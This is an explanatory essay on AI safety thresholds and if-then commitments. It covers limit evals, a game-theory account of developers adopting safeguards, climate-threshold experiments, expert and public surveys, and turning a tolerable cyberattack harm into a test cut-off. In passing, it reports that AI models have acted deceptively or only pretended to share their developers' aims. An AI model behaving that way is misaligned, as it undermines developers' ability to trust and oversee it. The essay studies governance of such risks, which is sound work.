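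The early safety frameworks defined their thresholds in vague terms. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) includes two examples, Google's threshold for a model "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats and OpenAI's for one that gives "meaningfully improved assistance". Such wording did little harm while models failed even easy tests, since a model that can't answer questions about biology is below the threshold on any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, people need to know how hard the next test should be, which the wording doesn't specify.

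*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It suggests that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they would have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and developers have not paused. But because nobody made those promises, the post is better evidence that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them than that a written commitment would have failed, and that tendency is a reason to write the commitment down.

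To fix the vague wording, Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within a year or so. For a weapons threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in real conditions, but no remaining practical test could show that, so the developer should assume the model may have the capability and act. Designers can then work backward from the limit eval to tests that are easier to run, which check for skills a model would need to pass it. A model that lacks those skills is probably below the threshold.

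People still argue about the evidence, but they do so earlier, when nobody knows the result. How much this helps depends on whether a test can capture the threshold, and Karnofsky proposes conditions for choosing one. The capability that triggers a commitment, which he calls a "tripwire capability", should be part of a plausible account of how harm would come about, be something that might emerge fairly soon, and be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval. The potential damage should be very large, with either a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult, because if they were quick and cheap, developers could apply them as soon as the risk looked plausible, and nobody would need to agree on a threshold.

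He offers six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Two concern hacking: strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. The other two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

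All this helps to establish whether a model has a capability, but not whether its safeguards are sufficient, which was the question that divided Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5. Google DeepMind's first framework did not match safeguards to capabilities, and left the company to decide case by case. The parties could settle much of this in advance too. Karnofsky suggests that a safeguard should count as adequate only if a dedicated team of attackers, perhaps from outside the company, has tried to defeat it and failed. The parties would still have to agree on how skilled the team must be and how long it gets.

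### Deciding before a product is at stake

The two people in the $100 million example have made something like a bet. If the capability appears, the sceptic has lost and, with $100 million at stake, has a reason to find fault with the test. Stix and Maas warn that agreements of this kind can be brittle, because the parties never examined why they disagreed and so can't tell when the agreement will break.

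The timing of the decision matters. Sunstein defines a rule as something that settles outcomes before particular cases arise, leaving whoever applies it little to do except find the facts. A company that promises in January to hold back any model that passes a certain test doesn't yet know whether its next model will pass. In November, with a trained model, a launch date and a rival about to release, its managers would find it much easier to persuade themselves that the risk was acceptable. They could still break the promise, but everyone who had read it would be able to see that they had.

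A rule made early is also made with less knowledge. Sunstein compares a requirement that pilots be competent with a ban on pilots over 70. The ban is easier to apply, but it grounds a capable pilot of 71 and does nothing about a poor one of 50. AI thresholds can fail in both ways, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A developer needs some way to revise its threshold, or it will end up enforcing a mistake, but freedom to revise it at any time would remove most of the benefit of deciding early. A reasonable compromise is to let revisions apply only to models that the developer has not yet tested. Even then, a developer that writes its own threshold can rewrite the rule about revisions, and several have changed their thresholds, as a later section describes.

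Managers who can't move a fixed threshold may instead pressure the people who produce the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work to make this harder. For biological weapons, one assessor would estimate how much a model helps with choosing an agent, another would estimate how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and others would assess the later stages, up to the agent's release. Assessors who see only one stage can't easily adjust their numbers to produce the result the company wants. They could still all guess that the company prefers low numbers, so Koessler and colleagues also recommend using outside assessors and having regulators check the results.

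### Two developers and one safeguard

Even a developer that is sincere about safeguards may hesitate to adopt them alone. Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and annoy customers, who can go to a competitor. Attackers can do the same, and then the safeguards achieve little. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework protects society effectively only if all the relevant organisations offer similar protection. Karnofsky notes that voluntary commitments can include an escape clause that lets a developer drop its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

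Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, or floor, with a shared way of measuring it, though any company could still be stricter. They argue that without a floor, a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds can claim to meet much the same standard as its competitors, which pressures the others to match it.

A simple game shows when a floor would work. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to add a safeguard that costs 3 (in, say, hundreds of millions of dollars). If misuse goes unchecked, each developer loses 4 through lawsuits, lost customers and emergency regulation.

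In one version of the game, the developers know that preventing the harm takes both safeguards, perhaps because attackers will use whichever model is unprotected. Each developer then loses 4 unless both act. In the other version, they think it equally likely that one safeguard is enough or that both are needed. Each safeguard then lowers each developer's expected loss by 2, from 4 with no safeguards. The table gives each developer's total loss, including the cost of its own safeguard, so lower numbers are better.

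| Who adds the safeguard | Known requirement | Uncertain requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |
| Only A | A loses 7, B loses 4 | A loses 5, B loses 2 |
| Only B | A loses 4, B loses 7 | A loses 2, B loses 5 |
| Neither | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 4, B loses 4 |

Both versions give the same result if both developers act, and the same result if neither does. They differ only when one acts alone.

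When the requirement is known, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A expects B to act, A loses 3 by acting and 4 by not acting, so A acts. If A expects B to do nothing, A loses 7 by acting and 4 by not acting, so A does nothing. Economists call this a coordination game. Each developer wants to do what the other does, and both prefer that both act. Trust is still necessary, because A should act only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. But if B can see A's safeguard before choosing, A can safely go first, because B will follow to avoid the larger loss.

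With the uncertain requirement, A does better by not acting, whatever B does. If B acts, A loses 2 by not acting and 3 by acting. If B doesn't act, A loses 4 by not acting and 5 by acting. The same is true for B, so neither acts and each loses 4, although each would have lost only 3 if both had acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Going first doesn't help, because B would benefit from A's safeguard without applying its own.

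So the claim that no developer loses by acting first is true in one version of the game and false in the other. Announcing a common floor doesn't change the uncertain version, because each developer would still prefer the other to comply. But enforcing the floor with a penalty of more than 1 for lacking the safeguard makes acting the better choice, whatever the other developer does.

The game also assumes that the developers themselves suffer the loss, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are mostly other people. If each developer bore only 2 of the loss of 4, neither would pay 3 for a safeguard, even if it knew exactly what was required and trusted its rival completely.

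### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested this difference in experiments where people had real money at stake. The experiments were about climate change, where countries might cut emissions enough to avoid a catastrophic tipping point but don't know exactly where it is. Barrett, who had worked out the theory, argued that if countries know the tipping point and the catastrophe is bad enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that fell short would bring the catastrophe on itself as well.

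Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. When players knew how much joint effort would avert a catastrophe, they generally made that effort, even if the size of the loss was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much effort was needed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to contribute, but neither was binding. Then they all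 chose their contributions at the same time.

Ten groups played with a known threshold of 150 chips, or 15 per player. The other groups knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had chosen. The wider the range, the less each chip is worth. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation is possible up to a width of about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95) and fails beyond that.

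| Threshold, in chips | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The prediction held up well. With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that had not guaranteed their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With the three wider ranges, every group suffered the loss except one playing with 100 to 200, which had secured a 7% chance of avoiding it. In samples this small, chance could explain the drop from eight groups to four, but not the gap between the two narrowest conditions and the rest. Players made promises in every condition, but most kept them only where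 doing so was also in their interest, or nearly so.

An uncertain threshold was still better than none. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared the known threshold and the widest range with a game in which damage rose steadily with no catastrophe. Groups contributed an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. The results for the two threshold conditions match those in the other 2014 paper down to small details, so they appear to come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

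The uncertainty in these games never changed, whereas in practice evidence improves as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each person had $40 and lost 90% of what they had kept if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew at first only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of those groups learned that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $108–$132 encouraged cooperation, though not reliably enough to prevent the loss, and narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help. Better evidence may come too late for groups that have already got used to contributing little.

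The threshold in the experiments was the amount of joint effort needed to avert disaster, whereas a capability threshold in AI policy marks the point at which developers should begin making an effort. The experiments therefore don't show that AI developers will cooperate once someone sets a precise capability threshold. A developer might know for certain that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still not know whether its safeguards, together with everyone else's, will prevent a catastrophe. It would then be in much the same position as the players who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips.

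The closer match in AI is a precise requirement for the safeguards. If anything, the experiments support being exact about the safeguards an if-then commitment requires at least as much as about the threshold that triggers them. Players in the experiments also lost €15 automatically, whereas a developer that ignores a threshold faces no penalty unless someone imposes one. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that where uncertainty is large, countries need to create their own penalties, and pointed to the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

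The players were also anonymous students with equal resources who made one real decision, or ten in the later study. AI developers are few, unequal and well known to each other, and they face the same problem with every new model. Repetition may help them, since each can respond to a rival's carelessness when the next model comes, but no player in the experiments was in the position of the developer with the most to gain from a quick release.

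### Checking and explaining a threshold

Penalties require someone to check who has complied. A speed limit, Sunstein's example, is easy to enforce because a police officer needs only a reading from a radar gun. If the law said only "do not drive unreasonably fast", the officer and the driver could argue about the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. A clear AI threshold should be easier to enforce than a vague one for the same reason. It also gives test designers a definite target and helps a company plan its hiring.

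There is no simple way to measure dangerous capabilities. In the ideal test of Karnofsky's weapons threshold, researchers would give determined people without expertise a laboratory, the AI model and instructions to make and release a weapon, then compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, and a safer version, with similar tasks and a harmless substitute for the pathogen, would take a lot of time and money. Researchers could also ask a human expert to play the part of a future model and advise amateurs by chat, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Quick question-and-answer tests take far less time and money, but are much weaker evidence of whether an amateur would succeed.

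The cost of testing a model depends on how close it is to the threshold. Most models are far below it, and failing a cheap test is enough to show this. Only the few that come close need expensive tests, and these are also the models people will argue about. Since no test can completely rule out a capability, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model appears to be approaching the threshold. This makes the threshold safer, but the parties must also agree on the size of the buffer.

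Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold. They cite a review by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, of twelve published safety policies. All twelve described some means of accountability, but only nine included capability thresholds, and only nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Compliance is even harder to check when a threshold is stated as an amount of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators might have to produce their own risk estimates to check the company's.

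A clear threshold is at least easier to explain. A minister or a journalist can understand "a model that can guide an amateur through making a weapon" without following the statistics behind the test, and can ask the company whether its model can do that yet.

### Permission below the threshold

Many drivers treat a speed limit of 60 as permission to drive at 60, even in fog. A developer could likewise take a threshold to mean that any model below it is safe enough to release as it is. This reading has some basis, because Koessler and colleagues describe capability thresholds as setting conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, one of which is that the model's capabilities are below the threshold. Sceptics of AI risk accept thresholds partly because of that permission.

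The permission matters most for harms that add up. Suppose a rule allows each model to cause expected harm of up to 10 units a year. Ten models at 9 units each would all comply, but their combined expected harm would be 90 units. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than damage that builds up through many small incidents, which society may have to handle by noticing it and responding. He suggests that defenders might contain AI-assisted fraud this way, because early cases would lead banks to improve their detection. That is plausible, but some people would be defrauded before detection improved.

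Traffic law covers the driver in the fog by making careless driving an offence at any speed. British nuclear regulation has an equivalent rule for risks between its two limits. A company must keep reducing such a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so it may have to pay for a safeguard that costs somewhat more than the harm it would prevent. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to a 1974 British law and report that critics find it vague, excessively cautious and bad for innovation.

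The vagueness is hard to avoid. A duty to do what is reasonable brings back the kind of judgement the threshold was supposed to replace, and a company and its regulator can argue about "grossly disproportionate" as they might have about "dangerous". But they would be arguing about how much extra care to take with a model below the upper threshold, while the safeguards above it stayed compulsory. A common floor that merely allows companies to be stricter, as Anterola and colleagues propose, puts less pressure on them to take that extra care. A developer racing its competitors has the same reason not to exceed the legal minimum as it had not to adopt safeguards alone before the minimum existed.

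## What experts and industry agree on, and who should set the line

Experts agree fairly widely that neither companies nor governments alone should set a common minimum standard for all developers. They are much less sure where a threshold should lie or what should happen to a model that crosses it.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence. It is by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford University and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers from government, business, universities and civil society. The rest were AI researchers from outside the network. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could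 skip any of them. Another 45 people, a few of whom had also taken the survey, sent written answers to a public consultation on the OECD's AI website.

### Agreement on what makes a good threshold

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
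| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
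| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Some of the agreement on the highest-rated qualities is unsurprising, since few people would argue for a threshold that nobody can verify. Respondents also favored "future-proof" thresholds (1.47), but the term has two nearly opposite meanings. Schuett and colleagues point out that it can describe a threshold that survives technological change or one that is updated often. They meant the second, but some respondents may have been endorsing the first.

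The experts wanted a limit on unacceptable risk (1.25), but they objected to having only one. They preferred separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

Respondents were less sure whether thresholds should be numerical. On that statement, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. This uncertainty is in tension with the wish for outside verification, because an outsider can check whether a model completed a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten, but not whether it gives "meaningful" help to an attacker. A threshold doesn't need a number if it names a test that a model either passes or fails, but somebody then has to choose the test.

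The experts also had no favourite way to justify a particular risk threshold. They gave mild support to basing thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), on limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and on weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They tended to agree that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82).

Respondents favored consequences that leave the final decision open. If a model crosses a capability threshold, they wanted the company to add safeguards (average 1.23) and tell an independent public body (1.16). They were less keen on making the company pause development and deployment when it can't provide adequate safeguards (0.83). A strict ban on releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged exactly zero, probably because respondents were divided. The statement was not among the five with the most neutral answers or the five with the most "don't know"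 answers, so roughly 70% of respondents or more must have taken a side, with support and opposition cancelling out.

The survey defined a capability threshold as including the safeguards that a model needs. Respondents agreed that such thresholds should exist, but they agreed just as strongly that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given capability (both scored 1.13).

The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, or for which problems. Schuett and colleagues accept that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and some participants questioned this in their written answers. The experts also responded two years ago, about eighteen months before any model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Some might now feel more strongly about pausing development.

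### Where private-sector respondents differed

Respondents who worked in the private sector were cooler than the others towards several proposals.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out systems for closer examination | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Set separate thresholds for models with downloadable weights | −0.417 | 0.515 |
| Derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |
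| Notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.500 | 1.333 |

These answers fit a preference for leaving judgements to the company. A compute threshold brings in a regulator before the company has tested anything, and a company that derives its capability thresholds from risk has to state how much risk it accepts. But the answers could also come from practical experience, because people who build or use these systems may know better than most how poor a guide compute is and how unreliable the risk estimates are. Both groups supported notifying a public body, though not equally strongly.

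The comparison probably rests on very few people. Schuett and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but every private-sector average is a multiple of 1/12 and every other average is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests as few as 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. In a group of 12, one person switching from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" moves the average by 0.17, so the −0.083 on deriving capability thresholds from risk is effectively zero. The "private sector" group also includes many firms that don't develop advanced models.

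### What developers know

Each developer currently sets its own thresholds, as 16 companies agreed to do in Seoul a few months before the survey. This is close to the arrangement the experts rejected most firmly.

The case for letting developers set the line is that they see what a model can do before anyone else, run most of the tests, and would have to build the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members set thresholds. Company staff and outside specialists identify how an attacker might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and then which capabilities the attacker would need from it, work that a legislature would do badly.

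But a company can know how a model could cause a disaster without knowing how large a chance of disaster other people should have to live with. The Frontier Model Forum concedes this, and regards the acceptable balance of risks and benefits as a matter for "inclusive public discourse", with input from many groups and suitable institutions to represent them. So the industry body and its critics agree on the principle, but disagree about who decides in the meantime and whether anyone can overrule the company.

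The companies' policies show little sign of public input. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to accept. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on the question, although the Seoul commitments had called for thresholds set with input from trusted actors. The scores cover only what the documents contain, so a company may have consulted people without writing it down.

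Companies that set their own thresholds also choose very different ones. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which set its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times xAI's financial figure. The British government's register of national risks falls between the two, where "catastrophic" starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

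### What governments can claim

Newman, Raman and colleagues argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", because everyone bears the risk. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers know their products best but an independent body decides how much risk is tolerable. They also doubt that cross-industry groups are independent, since the leading developers fund them almost entirely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the same Berkeley centre, cites a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

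An elected government has a stronger claim to set the line than any other third party, because voters can remove it and it can force a company to comply. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), elected representatives, regulators and experts have mostly set American safety limits through deliberation, even for nuclear systems during the Cold War. The paper warns that military priorities can displace this process, so that officials put the state's interests ahead of the risks to individuals.

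A government's claim to legitimacy weakens when voters can't see the threshold. The officials who suspended Fable 5 acted on unpublished criteria, and classified tests determine which models the American framework of August 2026 covers. There are good reasons not to publish a test about weapons, but citizens who have seen neither the threshold nor the test result have to trust the government much as they would otherwise have to trust the company. This may be part of why the surveyed experts also rejected thresholds set by governments alone, though much less firmly than thresholds set by companies alone.

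### Panels, and who is responsible

The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. This is easy to support because the statement they rated did not specify how many seats each group would get or what would happen if the members disagreed. A respondent could have had in mind a panel that can outvote the companies or one in which the companies have a veto.

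When asked whose views should inform thresholds, respondents rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the general public lowest (0.66), with the people most affected in between (1.04). Academics were the largest group of respondents, so this ranking may be a little self-serving. Some participants justified it better by saying that people without technical knowledge may struggle to contribute.

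*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) gives some idea of what a large panel can agree on. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks and weapons, and each rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable various groups were and how much responsibility each group had for dealing with it.

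Members of the public affected by AI typically received scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk.

The study's responsibility ratings don't settle who should set a threshold. Its definition of responsibility combined a group's obligation to act, its skills and resources, and its part in causing the harm. A factory owner can be fully responsible for preventing pollution without having the right to decide how much of it the neighbours must breathe. If anything, the ratings support limits set by someone other than developers, because the developers who would pay for precautions are not the people who would suffer most without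 them. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation has the same gap between passengers and engineers, and that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to close it. They also warn that if responsibility is spread widely, nobody may take it on. Developers and governments could also fail together, if competition leads developers to press for weaker rules and governments give in.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached consensus mostly on the extreme ratings. The researchers thought the experts' remaining disagreements about responsibility were largely about values, such as where liability should lie between the company that supplies the computers and the one that trains the model. Better data won't resolve those disagreements, and it probably won't settle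 how much risk is tolerable either, so a panel would need a rule for deciding without consensus.

Companies might not take up the responsibility experts assign to them. In a follow-up study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks companies mentioned most, but almost no company acknowledged the broader risk from models with dangerous capabilities. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers that were not publicly listed, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public.

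### How much risk the public accepts

The people rated most vulnerable have had little direct say in setting thresholds, but pollsters have begun to ask them. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of flying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. The preference is clear, but it isn't yet a threshold, because nobody has settled whether to count the risk from AI per conversation, per model or per year. Aviation has an obvious unit in the flight. Respondents could also ask for more safety without having to give anything up for it.

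Questions that include a trade-off are more informative. In the same survey, 80% of the Australians said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% under present policies, and at 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which may not be what the Australians had in mind. Specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Still, even 12% is far above what most of the Australians said they would tolerate. Noetel is also a leading author of the Delphi study, and uses the survey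 to argue for laws specific to AI.

Other polls show similar unease. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, more like that for medicines than industry self-regulation. Most wanted developers either never to build AI that matches human experts or to build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

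Many people who tell pollsters they want AI to be as safe as flying also drive, which is far more dangerous. Regulators in other industries have sometimes based limits on the risks people accept in daily life, which economists call revealed preferences. The experts surveyed in 2024 were evenly balanced on doing this for AI (−0.02). One objection is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose hospital care because of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

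The public, developers and independent experts could each make a different part of the decision. Citizens, through their representatives, are well placed to say how much harm is too much, even if they can't say which test result corresponds to it. Developers and specialists can work out the test. To check the results, the surveyed experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Whoever converts the tolerable harm into a test would still have a good deal of power, because they could loosen the limit without appearing to change it.

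It also requires someone to set a limit on a model's total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers usually assess each risk separately in their frameworks and often don't address how a model's risks add up.

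## From tolerable harm to a testable cut-off: AI-assisted cyberattacks

Suppose a legislature decides that a new AI model may add no more than $1 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. Developers can test whether the model finds a flaw in a program or breaks into a simulated network, but they can't directly test how many dollars of damage it would cause. Someone must therefore work out which test result corresponds to $1 billion, and how well the safeguards must work for a model that gets that result. This is easier to try for cyberattacks than for other kinds of misuse, because cyberattacks happen every day and much of the harm is financial. Anterola and colleagues attempted it in July 2026. They admit that many of their inputs are guesses, but they wrote the guesses down, so anyone can see which ones affect the result.

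### How aviation and nuclear power do it

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft loses control only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing control in any given hour is one in ten billion, which is within the limit. This turns the limit on crashes into a limit on how often each system may fail, which a manufacturer can check.

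Nuclear engineers reason in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale example as the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts worked backward from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forward from a first fault to its possible outcomes. An operator needs such estimates to compare its risk with the British limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year.

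A limit also needs a scope, meaning the people and hazards it covers. US nuclear regulators apply one limit to individuals within a mile of a plant and another to the population within 50 miles. American rocket-launch rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, including flying debris and toxic gas, and now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Koessler and colleagues use the launch rules to explain why a limit must be stricter when it covers less. The legislature's $1 billion limit would be ten times looser if it applied separately to each of ten kinds of cyberattack. It would also have no equivalent of the 50-mile radius, because an attack can reach any computer connected to the internet.

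Multiplying the failure rates of two aircraft systems works only because the failures are independent. Attackers adapt, and may wait for a moment when several defences are weak at once, so the same multiplication can give far too low an answer. The records are worse too. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and as attackers come to use AI for routine work, it gets harder to say how much damage they would have done without it. Last year's incidents may also involve much weaker models than this year's. (For biological weapons the evidence is so thin that Anterola and colleagues could not complete the calculation at all.)

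### From an attack to a test score

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for getting from a harm to a test. They first choose scenarios. Combining the types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattacks, so they keep those with a track record, drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and add a few that AI might make newly possible.

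One scenario might be a criminal group attacking a medium-sized company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The analysts split the scenario into four quantities: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They then split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into the network and taking over more machines. Small stages are easier to match with a test, but if each expert imagines a slightly different route through them, their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

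The first set of estimates covers attackers who use little or no AI and comes largely from past incidents. Experts review these figures. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. That is a good sign, though a planted error is probably easier to spot than a mistake most of the field shares.

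The analysts then need an indicator, a measurement they can use as a proxy for the danger. It should be a test that other researchers trust, that has tasks resembling the attack, and that the best models haven't already mastered. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a well-known set of hacking challenges, because leading models already score about 93% on it. They chose The Last Ones, the simulated company network, but models have improved on it so fast that it too may soon be unable to distinguish between strong models.

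To connect test scores with harm, Murray and colleagues pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal group using a model would be to get through this stage of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts follow a version of the Delphi method, with a discussion between rounds. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. A computer then draws many combinations of values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage for each level of model skill.

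The cut-off is the first task at which the estimated damage exceeds the limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the estimates are $300 million a year for a model that can solve the third task, $1.4 billion for the fourth and $10 billion for the fifth. If the limit is $1 billion, a model that solves the fourth task needs more safeguards. A developer can run the test and get a yes or a no, but the result is only as good as the experts' answers, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well. Murray and colleagues therefore also experiment with language models as substitute experts, after comparing the models' answers with those of humans.

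### Pairing the test with a safeguard

When a model passes the cut-off, its developer knows that it needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a test score. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations a month in which users get past them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the model reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

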